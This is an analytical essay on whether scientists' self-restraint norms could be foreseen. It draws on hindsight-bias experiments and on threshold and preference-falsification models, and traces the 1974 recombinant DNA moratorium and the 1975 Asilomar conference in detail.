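# Whether rapid self-restraint norms among scientists were foreseeable in advance

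## What it means to foresee a norm of restraint

A self-restraint norm is a shared expectation within a field that its members will not do certain work they are able to do. It sometimes takes the form of a moratorium, an agreed or requested stop to a defined class of work until some condition holds or a period ends. Such restraint is odd in a profession that rewards whoever publishes first, because a laboratory that stops gives its rivals a chance to get ahead. Yet in 1974 molecular biologists responded to a published request by pausing some of the most promising experiments in their field within months. It is unclear whether anyone could have predicted this, although later accounts tend to make it look like the natural response of conscientious people to a new hazard. The question matters to people who want to forecast restraint in other fields, including the development of artificial intelligence.

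Three cases from the life sciences supply most of the evidence. In July 1974 a committee led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues worldwide to defer certain experiments with recombinant DNA (DNA spliced together from different organisms). The following February, a conference at Asilomar in California agreed to replace the pause with safety rules. In October 2014 the US government paused new funding for gain-of-function research (experiments expected to make a pathogen more transmissible or more harmful) on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that twin girls had been born from embryos whose DNA he had edited. Prominent researchers then called for a global moratorium on germline editing (changing DNA in eggs, sperm or embryos so that descendants can inherit the change), but governments did not adopt one.

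Berg's committee had no power over anyone, so its 1974 stop held only as long as individual researchers went along with it. Someone trying to predict it would have needed to know the mood of the research community. In the 2014 pause, a funder withheld money from a class of work, which bound grantees whether or not they agreed, so the thinking of a few officials in Washington mattered more. The call for a global germline moratorium needed governments to act, so predicting a moratorium would have required knowing the intentions of many governments at once.

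### A test for foreseeability

An outcome was foreseeable if a careful observer, using only evidence available at the time, would have given it a substantially higher probability than its base rate, which is how often it occurs among comparable situations, including those in which nothing happened. This definition is stricter and more useful than the common one, by which people often call an event foreseeable only because they can now see its causes.

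To apply the definition, an observer first needs to choose a date. The members of Berg's committee knew the day before they published their request that a call was coming, but nobody could have expected one in 1969, because the technique did not yet exist. A claim that the moratorium "was foreseeable" therefore means little without a lead time. The observer cannot use evidence from after the chosen date, which excludes memoirs and most histories, except where they reproduce older documents. The event also needs a description that could turn out false. "Biologists will grow concerned" is too vague because it can hardly fail. A better prediction is "Before the end of the year, at least five working researchers will publicly ask their colleagues to stop a named class of experiments."

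The base rate is the hardest part to estimate, because moratoria leave a published literature, while worries that come up at a meeting and then fade leave almost no record. A rate computed from the famous cases will therefore be too high. To take invented numbers, suppose that one in twenty episodes of serious private worry ends in a public call to stop. If the evidence in a particular episode justified a probability of 30%, a call was foreseeable, even though a sensible observer would still have bet against it. At only 7%, a call was not foreseeable in any useful sense, even if one came the following week.

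"Would it happen?" also combines four separate questions: whether a call for restraint comes, when it comes, whether peers comply, and how long the restraint lasts. An observer might have good grounds to expect a call within the decade but no idea of the year. The importance of each question also varies from case to case. Grantees under a funding pause comply nearly automatically, at least in the work the funder pays for, but compliance is the whole difficulty for a request backed only by its signatories' standing.

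An event can be foreseeable to an insider but not to an outsider on the same date, because insiders hear a field's private discussions and outsiders have only the public record. A conversation over dinner at a conference might justify a large change in an insider's estimate, while an equally careful outsider who didn't hear it would have no reason to change theirs.

### Hindsight bias

Anyone who applies this test today already knows how each case came out, and that knowledge is hard to put aside. People tend to judge an outcome more predictable once they know it, which psychologists call hindsight bias. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper, reports the classic experiments.

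In the first experiment, students in Israel read passages of about 150 words on events they were unlikely to know. One passage described the war that began in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal, another a near-riot in Atlanta in 1967, and two more came from a therapist's case reports. Each passage came with four possible outcomes, and the students assigned them probabilities adding up to 100%. A "Before" group read the passage alone. Four "After" groups read the same passage with an added sentence stating that one of the outcomes had happened. Each After group got a different outcome, so three of the four read something false. In one version, the Before group gave a British victory a 33.8% chance, while students who read that the British had won gave it 57.2%. False reports also raised the estimates. The Before group gave a Gurkha victory 21.3%, while students who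 believed it had happened gave it 38.4%.

Fischhoff ran six versions with four outcomes each, for 24 comparisons. Reporting that an outcome had occurred raised its judged probability in all 24, by between 3.6 and 23.4 percentage points and by 10.8 on average. A report roughly doubled the odds people gave an outcome. The effect was stronger for outcomes that had seemed improbable beforehand. That complicates the study of moratoria, because restraint by a competitive field is presumably one of those outcomes.

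Knowing the outcome also changed which facts seemed to matter. The passage on the Gurkha war mentioned that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Students given no outcome rated this detail 4.28 on a seven-point scale of relevance. Those who believed the British had won rated it 5.78, and those who believed the Gurkhas had won rated it 4.11. Fischhoff quotes Roberta Wohlstetter, who studied the American failure to anticipate Pearl Harbor: "After the event, of course, a signal is always crystal clear." An early letter of concern in the archives of molecular biology likewise looks like a sign of the coming moratorium because we know that one followed.

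Asking people to disregard an outcome they know does not help much. In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked 80 students to answer as if they did not know the outcome, but knowing it still raised the probability they gave it by 9.2 points on average. In a third, 94 students guessed how other students who did not know the outcome had answered, and the increase was 8.7 points. Neither figure was significantly smaller than the original 10.8. Just before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth also asked people to estimate how likely various events on the trips were. Between two weeks and six months afterwards, the same people tried to recall their estimates. They remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened. A scientist who recalls having expected a moratorium all along may therefore be sincere but wrong.

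Fischhoff allowed that the rise in probability is not always a mistake. Someone who had seen four similar wars, two of them won by the Gurkhas, would be right to raise his estimate on hearing of another Gurkha victory. One-off events have no such record, so nobody can check the estimate. If a person claims that the chance of thermonuclear war in the 1960s was 7%, or 98.6%, the absence of a war cannot prove him wrong, because it refutes only an estimate of 100%. Estimates about Asilomar have the same problem, which is why the test relies so heavily on comparable cases.

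The effect is well known, but its size is unsettled. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replication attempts, lists one success and two failures. In the success, Chen and colleagues reran the second experiment with 890 people in 2021 and found a clear effect, a standardised difference of 0.60. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, repeated it with 431 Brazilians under a plan registered in advance and found no significant difference, although an exploratory analysis pooling all the comparisons found a small difference of 0.12. The other failure, by Pinto in 2024, has the same add-on about depressive symptoms as Seda's study and reports its result in almost the same words, so the two may rest on the same data. This evidence doesn't justify subtracting ten points from a historian's judgement as if that were a known correction. Working from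 documents older than the outcome is a sensible precaution whatever the size of the bias.

Hindsight bias also makes forecasts worse. In *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), Fischhoff described it as a form of overconfidence, in which people who see no surprises in the past go on to meet many in the future. A reader who finds the 1974 moratorium inevitable will probably be too sure about whether the next one will happen.

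### Thresholds

Even an observer who managed to forget the outcome, and who had excellent information about what everyone in the field wanted, might not be able to foresee a norm of restraint. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) gives a reason why. Its model covers decisions between two options where the advantages and disadvantages of each depend on how many other people choose it. A person's threshold is the number or share of others who must act before that person will. Granovetter's main example is a riot, which becomes safer to join as it grows, but he meant the model to apply to strikes, voting and the spread of inventions too. He expected teachers without tenure to have higher thresholds for striking than teachers with it. Junior scientists might likewise have higher thresholds than senior ones for joining a call to stop work.

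In Granovetter's example, a hundred people stand in a square, each with a threshold, which is the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins in. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join. Those two are enough for the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting. If the person with threshold 1 is replaced by someone with threshold 2, the instigator still breaks the window, but nobody joins, because everyone else needs at least two others to be rioting first. Granovetter imagined newspapers reporting a crowd of radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker among solid citizens in the second, even though the crowds differ only in one person's threshold, and only by one.

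The general rule is short. Let F(x) be the share of people whose threshold is x or less, and let r(t) be the share who have acted by time t. Then

r(t + 1) = F(r(t)),

and the process comes to rest where F(r) = r. What decides the outcome is the exact shape of F, and the average threshold can be a poor guide to it. Granovetter showed this with a more natural crowd, in which thresholds follow a bell curve around a mean of 25. With a standard deviation below about 12.2 the riot stalls at around six people or fewer. Just above that value it takes in nearly all 100. No survey of a scientific community would measure the spread of opinion finely enough to tell which side of such a line it was on.

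Chance in the make-up of the group has a similar effect. Granovetter imagined drawing crowds of 100 at random from the same large city, where thresholds are spread evenly from 0% to 99%. About 37% of such crowds contain no instigator, and another 14% contain exactly one instigator and nobody with the next threshold up, so in roughly half of them at most one person riots. When he also let people give extra weight to what their friends did, the crowd in which everyone would otherwise have rioted most often ended with a single rioter.

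Macy and Evtushenko (2020) later found that a small amount of randomness in individual behavior can make a group less sensitive to such chance differences in its membership, and so more predictable. In the square, for example, the missing person might no longer matter if the people with threshold 2 occasionally acted one step early. Granovetter's example is so fragile partly because the people in it follow their thresholds exactly.

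A riot becomes safer to join as more people join it. Similarly, as more scientists pause their research, each loses less by pausing and risks more censure by continuing. But the reward for continuing also grows, because fewer rivals remain. Applying the threshold model to research therefore assumes that the first two effects outweigh the third.

### Hidden preferences

Granovetter took people's preferences as given and did not address how they formed. The economist Timur Kuran raised a further difficulty, that people often state in public a preference that differs from the one they hold in private. He called this preference falsification, and in *Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran 1989) he used it to explain why the French, Russian and Iranian revolutions surprised nearly everyone and then seemed inevitable.

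In Kuran's model, each person chooses which side to support openly by weighing the social rewards of joining the larger side against the psychological discomfort of misstating their own view. One person's choice has too little effect on the outcome to matter. When almost everybody appears to support the government, even people who detest it find it prudent to do the same, and their silence persuades others that the government is safe. In one of his numerical illustrations, zero open opposition is stable. If people come to expect opposition of less than 20%, it falls back to zero. If they come to expect more than 20%, each round of declarations encourages the next until everyone has changed sides. In another illustration, a fifth of the population privately wants complete change and still nobody changes sides. On this account, a shift in private opinion can help make a movement possible but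 cannot start one by itself, because either expectations or the rewards for taking a side must change.

Even insiders have failed to foresee revolutions. In September 1977, sixteen months before the Shah of Iran left the country, a CIA study described his position as very secure. In the spring of 1978 Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution from exile, told close associates that the Shah would survive, and as late as December his lieutenants were looking for a country to take him when his French visa ran out. Lenin told an audience in early 1917 that men of his age would not live to see Russia's great explosion. These people had better access than almost anyone and strong reasons to get it right. But Kuran acknowledged choosing revolutions that nobody had anticipated, so his cases show that inside knowledge can fail but can't be used to estimate how often it does.

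Kuran drew on Fischhoff's experiments on hindsight bias to explain why revolutions look inevitable afterwards, and he added that historians' sources are biased too. Once a regime falls, people reveal grievances they had concealed, and a writer of any school can assemble an explanation from them. Participants also have reason to claim that they opposed the regime earlier than they did. Kuran admired Alexis de Tocqueville for writing about the French Revolution almost entirely from papers older than 1789. In *Now out of Never* (1991), he applied the theory to the fall of communism in Eastern Europe and concluded that revolutions will continue to surprise the world.

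Scientists depend on others in their field for grants, jobs and favourable reviews. A biologist who doubts a popular line of work may well keep quiet, and take her colleagues' silence as a sign that they have no doubts.

### Implications for the four questions

If Granovetter is right, it should be easier to foresee whether someone will call for restraint than whether others will heed the call. Somebody breaks a window in both versions of the square. Similarly, a call for restraint needs only one person, or a small committee, with a threshold near zero, and an insider might know who that person is. Under Kuran's theory, an outsider would find the call harder to foresee, because the field would seem contented until the letter appeared.

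Neither model predicts timing well. Granovetter's describes a sequence of steps but not how long they take. In Kuran's, a field can stay ready to tip for years until a minor event sets it off, much as rumours of food shortages helped to fill the streets of Petrograd in 1917. An observer might correctly judge that the potential for change was high without being able to predict the month. Kuran added that announcing that a revolution is likely may bring it on or prompt the government to prevent it. A widely believed prediction of a moratorium could likewise encourage doubters to speak, or lead laboratories to rush to finish their experiments first.

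In both models, compliance tends to be either nearly universal or almost absent. An observer who knew only that opinion in the field leaned mildly towards caution could not tell which would happen. Both models describe large numbers of people watching one another, so they are less relevant to a funding pause. Kuran gave people different weights in his model, reasoning that a lieutenant in the capital has more influence than a remote peasant. Where a handful of officials have nearly all the weight, forecasting depends mainly on knowing what those officials think.

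The simplest form of Granovetter's model doesn't cover how long a norm lasts, since nobody who has joined can leave, although he did note that departures from a crowd could set off a bandwagon in reverse. Kuran thought revolutionary governments turn on their own followers because many people who publicly support the new order privately prefer the old one. A moratorium that spread quickly might likewise include many scientists who would privately prefer to continue the work. Their public agreement could last a long time if each believed he was the only dissenter, or it could collapse as fast as it had formed once a few laboratories went back to work. Questioning the scientists privately would be a better way to tell which was likely than counting signatures.

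## The recombinant DNA moratorium of 1974

The biologists who asked for the 1974 moratorium had first worried about putting genes from the monkey virus SV40 (simian virus 40) into the bacterium *Escherichia coli* (*E. coli*). SV40 causes tumours in hamsters and makes human cells in a dish look like tumour cells. *E. coli* is common in human intestines and was also the standard organism of molecular biology laboratories. A laboratory strain that picked up the virus's tumour genes might colonise a careless researcher, multiply and spread to other people. Nobody knew how likely this was. Several million people had received polio vaccine accidentally contaminated with SV40, and their cancer rates showed no sign of having changed, which offered some reassurance. But those people had been exposed to the virus in its ordinary form, and nobody had any experience of its genes in a gut bacterium.

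To put a foreign gene into a bacterium, biologists join the gene to a piece of DNA that the bacterium will copy. A convenient choice is a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that many bacteria carry separately from their chromosome and copy as they grow. The bacterium copies any foreign gene in the ring too, so one cell can grow into a colony in which every cell carries the gene. Biologists call this cloning the gene.

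Until 1972, joining DNA from different organisms was difficult. In October 1971, David Jackson, in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, linked SV40 to a bacterial plasmid, but he relied on enzymes and expertise that few other places had. The following spring, a student of Herbert Boyer's in San Francisco isolated EcoRI, an enzyme that cuts DNA wherever a certain short sequence occurs. The cut is staggered, leaving each end with a short single strand with the sequence AATT, which pairs with another AATT. Any two pieces of DNA cut with EcoRI will therefore stick together, whatever organisms they came from, and a second enzyme then seals the join. Janet Mertz, a graduate student of Berg's, discovered the sticky ends with Ronald Davis. By June 1972 she was making hybrids of SV40 and a plasmid at very high efficiency, according to the historian Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and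 Its Commercial Fate*.

### Warnings inside the field, 1969 to 1972

Public unease about gene manipulation predated recombinant DNA techniques. In November 1969 James Shapiro and Jonathan Beckwith of Harvard isolated a single bacterial gene and used the occasion to warn that manipulating human genes might do harm. The *New York Times* ran a piece headed "Playing with Biological Fire". The Congressional Research Service (1972) later sent a House subcommittee a review of genetic engineering that cited widespread concern in Congress and among the public. An outsider could have read all of this, but Beckwith feared eugenics rather than infected laboratory workers, and someone who relied on his warnings would have expected a political fight over altering human beings.

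The fear of a dangerous bacterium began with Mertz's first project. She had joined Berg's laboratory in December 1970 and planned to clone SV40 genes in *E. coli*. In June 1971 she described the plan at a summer course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory. Robert Pollack, the microbiologist who taught the course, was appalled, and he telephoned Berg on 28 June. In the DNA Learning Center clip *Outrage over recombinant DNA, Paul Berg*, Berg recalled Pollack asking whether he realised how dangerous the experiment would be. Berg told Discover that he was annoyed and told the caller to go to hell, and only later decided that he couldn't be sure the work was safe.

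Donald Fredrickson, who directed the National Institutes of Health (NIH) when it later wrote rules for this research, reported in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991) that Berg then consulted other biologists and visited virologists at NIH. One of the virologists, Andrew Lewis, remembered Berg saying that some colleagues saw a line in gene manipulation that nobody should cross until they knew more. In the autumn Berg told his group that he would postpone putting the hybrid DNA into *E. coli*. Yi placed the decision in the winter, after Berg had talked to the Stanford geneticist Joshua Lederberg. Mertz had already told Berg that she would not go on with her project. Jackson's hybrid molecules existed by then, but nobody in the laboratory put them into a living cell. This first halt covered one laboratory, followed pressure from one colleague, and left no public record.

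Lewis had a harder time getting his own concerns addressed. He had found hybrids of SV40 and a respiratory virus that could reproduce unaided. In August 1971 James Watson, co-discoverer of DNA's structure and director of Cold Spring Harbor, complained to him that he had not shared them and listed ways to force him to. Lewis answered that recipients should first acknowledge the hazards and agree to precautions. He sent the samples a month later, and NIH eventually adopted precautions of the kind he wanted. An observer would have learned from this exchange that molecular biologists could accept conditions on sharing samples, but it gave no reason to think they would accept a pause in research. Watson, who would sign the 1974 request for a pause, seemed one of the people least likely to ask for one.

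Word of Berg's decision spread through the field in 1972. When Mertz presented her new hybrids at a tumour virus meeting at Cold Spring Harbor that August, someone asked whether she had put them into *E. coli*. She replied that she had destroyed them in an autoclave, a steam steriliser, because of the possible hazard. At the end of September, about 50 molecular biologists from 12 countries met in Basel for a workshop on the enzymes that cut DNA, and one evening they held an open discussion of hybrid molecules and their "potential biohazards". None of this reached the newspapers. Mertz and Davis published their method in November, stating that it could recombine any two DNAs with the right cutting sites. By the end of 1972, an outsider who could follow the journals might have seen that splicing DNA was about to become easy, but would have had trouble learning that a leading laboratory had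 already held back.

### The tumour virus meeting of January 1973

Berg had asked Pollack to help him organise a conference on the hazards of tumour viruses. It met at Asilomar in California on 22–24 January 1973, two years before the better-known conference there. About 100 scientists attended, nearly all of them American. The organisers did not invite the press, though they later published the proceedings. Berg told the participants that if they did not at least define the hazards, they would be playing Russian roulette, including with people who depended on scientists' judgement for their safety.

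The participants found no evidence that any known virus caused cancer in humans. Lewis recalled that they left less concerned about the viruses in their laboratories. Some feared that discussing hazards would cause unnecessary alarm, and others feared that safety equipment would take money from research. Francis Black of Yale argued that, if the work brought cancer under control, the lives saved might justify the deaths of five or ten people. Fredrickson noted that the published proceedings do not mention recombinant DNA experiments, although Berg's interrupted experiment had prompted the meeting.

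Berg remained uneasy. He tested his laboratory staff for antibodies to SV40 and found them in everyone, which meant that all had been exposed, though none was ill. After eighteen months, the episode had led to one postponed experiment, a conference and some advice about laboratory technique. Only a few people seemed worried enough to consider stronger measures.

### The Gordon Conference vote and the Singer–Söll letter

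The next step depended on Boyer disclosing an unpublished result. In March 1973 he and Stanley Cohen, who worked down the hall from Berg at Stanford, used EcoRI to join two plasmids carrying resistance to different antibiotics, and the hybrid multiplied inside *E. coli*. Cohen wanted to keep this quiet until they published, but Boyer described it in June at the Gordon Conference on Nucleic Acids, a private meeting in New Hampshire. Time's *Doomsday* put the attendance at about 140 molecular biologists. It named Cohen as the speaker, but Yi's and Fredrickson's reconstructions both point to Boyer. Someone in the audience exclaimed that they could now combine any DNA.

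Ed Ziff and a colleague, both from Cambridge, asked the conference's chairs that afternoon for a discussion of the hazards. The chairs were Maxine Singer, a biochemist at NIH, and Dieter Söll of Yale. Singer knew Berg, and in 1970 had invited him to dinner with Leon Kass, who wrote on the social consequences of biology. With half a day of the conference left, she and Söll opened the Friday morning session with the subject. Within about half an hour, those still present had voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences, a body of eminent scientists that advises the US government, and its Institute of Medicine to set up a committee. They also agreed to make their request public.

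The margin of the vote matters for a forecast because a narrow vote to publish would suggest that many biologists wanted to keep the problem inside the field. In an early draft of their letter, Singer and Soll (1973) wrote only that "a majority" of those attending had recognised the danger and voted to communicate their concern. That could mean a bare majority or nearly everyone, and people who had already gone home had no say. Even a unanimous vote would have shown only that biologists favoured asking a committee to study the problem, which requires no sacrifice from a laboratory.

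Berg thought the draft too strong. In a letter to Singer on 27 June, he objected to its statement that some hybrid molecules "are potentially hazardous", because he believed nobody could tell whether they were. He proposed adding that there was no present sign of a hazard. He also thought a study committee would be worthwhile and could calm people's worries. In the final version, Singer and Söll wrote more mildly that some molecules "may prove hazardous". This exchange is some of the best evidence about what could have been foreseen, because Berg wrote without knowing that he would lead the moratorium ten months later.

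Singer and Söll dated their letter 17 July 1973. Fredrickson wrote that it appeared in *Science* on 13 September, while *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research* (Peterson 2010) cites the issue of 21 September, with volume and page. The later date is almost certainly right, because *Science* dated its issues on Fridays, including the one that carried the 1974 request, and 13 September 1973 was a Thursday. Either way, by October anyone could read that a group of molecular biologists thought their own experiments might endanger the public.

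Paul Marks, who chaired the Academy's division of medical sciences, agreed that there should be a study committee, but wrote that he was as concerned about unreasonably gloomy predictions as about the molecules. Singer suggested that Berg lead the committee, and the Academy's president, Philip Handler, asked him to do so.

### The decision of 17 April 1974

In October 1973, while the Academy was making these arrangements, John Morrow, another of Berg's students, showed with Cohen and Boyer that a frog gene could be copied in *E. coli* and transcribed into RNA, the first step in using it. Earlier hybrids had joined DNA from bacteria and their plasmids or, like Jackson's, had never entered a cell. Morrow's result meant that bacteria could probably copy almost any DNA. He had done the experiment without telling Berg, who was furious. Mertz, who had given up her own cloning project, wrote "Think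 of the possibilities" to a colleague at MIT in November.

Other laboratories wrote and telephoned Cohen to ask for his plasmid, pSC101. Some of them planned to insert tumour virus DNA, the experiment Berg had put off in 1971. "I was really shocked," Berg told Time. His private restraint had not removed the risk, because other people could now do the experiment with Cohen's plasmid and Boyer's enzyme.

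In early January 1974 Berg told the Academy that he would gather fewer than ten people for one day to plan how to review the dangers and benefits. He chose them himself, and they met at MIT on 17 April. The other six were Watson, David Baltimore, Daniel Nathans, Richard Roblin, Sherman Weissman and Norton Zinder. Singer could not come. Watson had wanted an international meeting. Berg remembered Zinder, a geneticist, telling the others that if they "had any guts at all" they would ask people not to do the experiments. By the end of the day the group, which had met to plan a review, had decided to ask biologists worldwide to stop certain work.

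When Berg brought the outline back to Stanford, Cohen, Boyer, Davis and the Stanford biochemist David Hogness asked to add their names, which brought the number of signatories to eleven. The Academy endorsed the recommendations, and the group announced them at a press conference on 18 July. *Science* published the letter on 26 July, and *Nature* carried it too.

The eleven asked scientists throughout the world to join them in voluntarily deferring two types of experiment:

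1. making new plasmids, able to copy themselves, that could give bacteria resistance to antibiotics or the ability to form toxins, where the strains did not already have these properties;
2. joining DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to plasmids or to other viral DNA.

They asked that the deferral last until scientists had better evaluated the hazards or developed adequate ways to stop the molecules from spreading. They also asked the NIH director to set up an advisory committee, and proposed an international meeting early in 1975. For experiments that joined other animal DNA to a plasmid or bacterial virus, they asked only that researchers weigh them carefully.

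The request was therefore narrower than the word "moratorium" suggests. It did not cover Morrow's frog experiment or similar work with fruit fly DNA, and much of the excitement was about experiments like these. But some signatories did give something up. Cohen's laboratory had recently moved a resistance plasmid from the bacterium *Staphylococcus aureus* into *E. coli*, which was close to the first type of experiment on the list. Berg gave up less because he had already abandoned the second type.

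### Compliance and what the signatories expected

Berg and Singer (1995), in *The recombinant DNA controversy*, wrote that the moratorium was "universally observed", despite widespread consternation about the restrictions, the reasons for them and the way they were announced. Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, repeated the sentence almost word for word, and the phrase also appears in the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. These accounts amount to one claim by the moratorium's organisers.

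Compliance with the moratorium was probably universal in published work, because a paper reporting a deferred experiment would have revealed the breach to rivals. But nobody inspected laboratories, and an unpublished experiment could easily have escaped notice, so it is safer to say that no breach is known than that compliance was universal.

Scientists also gave up fairly little by complying. The request covered two types of experiment and held for about seven months, until the conference of February 1975 replaced it with rules. The field was small, and the signatories included Cohen, who owned the most useful plasmid, and Boyer, whose laboratory was a main source of EcoRI. A newcomer planning a forbidden experiment might well have needed materials from someone who had just asked him not to do it, although EcoRI had already spread to other laboratories. The request had no legal force, but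 NIH paid for the great majority of the research and could have withdrawn its support from anyone who ignored it. In Britain the Medical Research Council, a major government funder, set up a working party to decide how British scientists should respond.

The signatories seem to have relied mainly on reputation. Berg later recalled thinking that the names of people who did these experiments would win the letter more acceptance from colleagues abroad. That shows how he hoped to get other scientists to comply, but not how likely he thought they were to do so. Estimates from the time are hard to find. In the letters and remarks that Fredrickson and Yi quote, scientists argue about the hazard and what to do, but none predicts whether others would comply.

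Berg came closest to giving a view on compliance in a December 1974 letter to Irving Crawford, a biologist who had attacked the moratorium. He rejected Crawford's idea of leaving safety to each investigator's sense of responsibility, writing that for many the temptation to do the "big experiment" was overpowering. The moratorium was then five months old and depended on individual scientists choosing to observe it. Berg was arguing for formal rules, so he may have exaggerated, but he doesn't seem to have taken universal compliance for granted.

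He also told Crawford that some colleagues had called the signatories irresponsible and defeatist, while others called them courageous. The critics complained openly and, as far as anyone knows, complied anyway, so they were not hiding their preferences as Kuran described. Kuran's account may fit the signatories better, since Berg later remembered that Cohen and Hogness came to think the exercise was stupid. But that memory dates from the 1990s and does not show what either man thought when he signed.

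### The four questions at three dates

The figures below are rough judgements of the chance, given the evidence at each date, that at least five working biologists would publicly ask their colleagues to stop a named class of genetic experiments before the end of 1974. They are more likely to be too high than too low, because anyone making these judgements today knows the outcome.

| Date | Insider's chance of a public call | Outsider's chance of a public call | Insider's chance of near-complete compliance, given a call |
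|---|---|---|---|
| January 1973 | 5% | 2% | 30% |
| October 1973 | 20% | 8% | 25% |
| May 1974 | 95% | 8% | 60% |

The base rate behind these figures must be low. *Time* could find no similar act of self-policing since physicists tried to keep atomic research secret in 1939, and scientists must have had many serious worries in between. The field's own record is too short to settle the rate. Before the Gordon Conference, biologists had raised at least three alarms, over Beckwith's gene in 1969, Lewis's hybrid viruses in 1971 and the tumour viruses discussed in January 1973, and none had led to a public request to stop. Three failures in a row are compatible, at the 95% level, with a true rate as high as 1 − 0.05^(1/3), or 63%.

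In January 1973 an insider knew that Berg and Mertz had stopped, that people had discussed hybrids in Basel, and that the tumour virus meeting had calmed its participants. The meeting was the most recent evidence, and it made a moratorium seem less likely. Cohen and Boyer had not yet done their experiment, so there was no basis for predicting when a moratorium would come. The evidence on whether scientists would comply was mixed. Berg had given way after a single telephone call, but Watson had tried to bully Lewis, and Black was prepared to accept deaths. No one could have said much about how long a halt would last either, although Berg's own had no end date and had already lasted more than a year.

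By October an outsider could have read the letter in *Science* and reasonably expected some public recommendation about recombinant DNA. Because the Academy was involved, 1974 or 1975 was a sensible guess for the date. The letter was weaker evidence for a moratorium, because Singer and Söll had asked for a study committee that might recommend "specific actions or guidelines", and committees usually prefer guidelines. The insider's figure is higher because an insider could have known that Berg was the likely chair and had once halted his own experiment. It is no higher than 20% because Berg had just told Singer that a committee could clear the air.

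The outlook for compliance was, if anything, worse in October than in January. After Berg's laboratory held back, Cohen and Boyer took the lead in cloning, using plasmids that involved no tumour virus. They broke no promise, and Morrow deliberately chose frog DNA because it was unlikely to raise safety concerns. Still, the most careful researchers had fallen behind, and an insider could reasonably have concluded that any laboratory that paused would lose ground to one that did not.

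In May 1974 the people who had been at MIT, and those they had told, knew that a request was coming. They did not know whether the Academy would endorse it or in which month it would be published. Everyone else was in roughly the same position as the previous autumn. New cloning papers had appeared, but there had been no public word of a stop, and fewer months remained for one to arrive. Berg and Singer wrote that the July call startled scientists around the world. If so, most of the profession had not known it was coming, including many people who worked with DNA every day.

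By May, insiders also had better grounds for predicting compliance. They knew that the request would cover a short list of experiments and that Cohen, Boyer, Davis and Hogness would sign it. The proposal for a conference in early 1975 made the moratorium's duration unusually easy to forecast, because researchers who disliked it could see when the discussion would reopen. An insider might have estimated an 80% or higher chance that the moratorium would last at least until then, provided it took hold. It was harder to judge whether it would end then, because the eleven had made ending it conditional on a better evaluation of the hazards, which might take years.

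### Whether the stop was foreseeable

Three years of warnings preceded the moratorium. One telephone call led to a postponed experiment, then a conference of 100 people, a vote at a larger conference, and a committee of the National Academy. Berg was involved at nearly every stage. Listed in sequence, these events make the 1974 request look like the natural next step.

But the list omits the contrary evidence. Participants left the January 1973 meeting reassured. Berg wanted Singer to tone down her letter, and Marks worried about gloomy predictions. Fischhoff's experiments suggest that someone who knows the outcome can easily read the reassuring documents as mere delays on the way to a moratorium. Until April 1974, every collective step had ended in a request for more discussion or better precautions. That record was good evidence that another committee would follow, but only modest evidence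 that it would ask scientists to stop work.

Chance is also a strong argument against foreseeability. If Boyer had kept quiet in New Hampshire, the conference would have had no new result to react to. He and Cohen published in November, so the alarm might have come a few months later, or from scattered journal readers with no meeting at which to vote. If Berg had invited other people to his one-day meeting, or if Zinder had not shared his thought, the group might have asked only for an international conference. It is very hard for an outsider to predict what seven people will decide in a day with no modern example to copy.

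This argument is weaker than it first appears, however, because most of Berg's guests had taken part in the January 1973 meeting and had already thought about the risks. They also faced a practical problem that made a stop more likely than the earlier record suggested. Laboratories were already asking for pSC101, some of them for tumour virus experiments, and an international meeting could not happen until 1975. If the group believed that those experiments might be dangerous, advice a year later would be useless, and asking people to wait was the only measure that could work in the meantime. An insider who learned of the plasmid requests in the winter of 1973–74, and knew that Berg was about to convene a committee, could reasonably have raised their estimate of the chance of a call to stop to perhaps 40%, some months before Zinder spoke.

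Insiders could have foreseen the call, weakly in the autumn of 1973 and more strongly as the requests for plasmids came in, but until the MIT meeting a sensible insider would still have bet slightly against it. Outsiders could have foreseen that the Academy would say something about recombinant DNA, but their evidence made a stop barely more likely than the base rate. Near-complete compliance was harder to foresee than the call, because the main reasons to expect it, the list of signatories and the narrowness of the request, did not exist until the last three months.

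## The Asilomar conference and how long its agreement lasted

The 1974 pause was meant to last until scientists could either judge the hazards better or contain them. When about 150 people met at Asilomar on 24 February 1975, they knew little more about the hazards than they had the previous summer. They ended the pause three days later anyway, because most of them thought containment could make up for what they did not know. The rules that replaced the pause stayed strict for nearly four years.

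### Who attended

Berg asked for suggestions but decided the final invitation list himself. According to Fredrickson, it included about 90 Americans and another 60 people from 12 other countries. Almost all the scientists were molecular biologists. Sixteen journalists also came, after promising not to file stories until the meeting ended.

Few participants had much experience with infectious disease. Ephraim Anderson, a British bacteriologist who had dealt with epidemics of gut infections, asked the members of one panel to raise their hands if they had handled organisms capable of causing an epidemic. They sheepishly admitted that they probably all had too little experience. Anderson later called the participants "a bunch of innocents abroad".

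Jonathan Beckwith, who had warned about gene manipulation in 1969, was invited but did not attend. He and eight colleagues in Science for the People, an activist group, sent an open letter asking for the moratorium to continue until the public had a say. Participants received copies but never formally discussed it. The people most likely to argue for a longer moratorium were therefore largely absent, and most of those present wanted to use the technique. An insider who had seen the invitation list could reasonably have estimated at least a 75% chance that the meeting would end the moratorium in some form.

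### Matching experiments to containment

Three working groups were responsible for proposing rules. Richard Novick's group, on plasmids and on viruses that infect bacteria, began work in November and wrote a long report sorting experiments into classes. The animal virus group misunderstood the schedule and wrote its two-page report on the Sunday night before the conference. It proposed handling most experiments under existing rules for moderate-risk tumour viruses. Andrew Lewis, who had insisted on precautions for his own hybrid viruses in 1971, was the only dissenter. He wanted such work to wait until somebody had developed safer carriers for the DNA, and a day later the group partly accepted his position.

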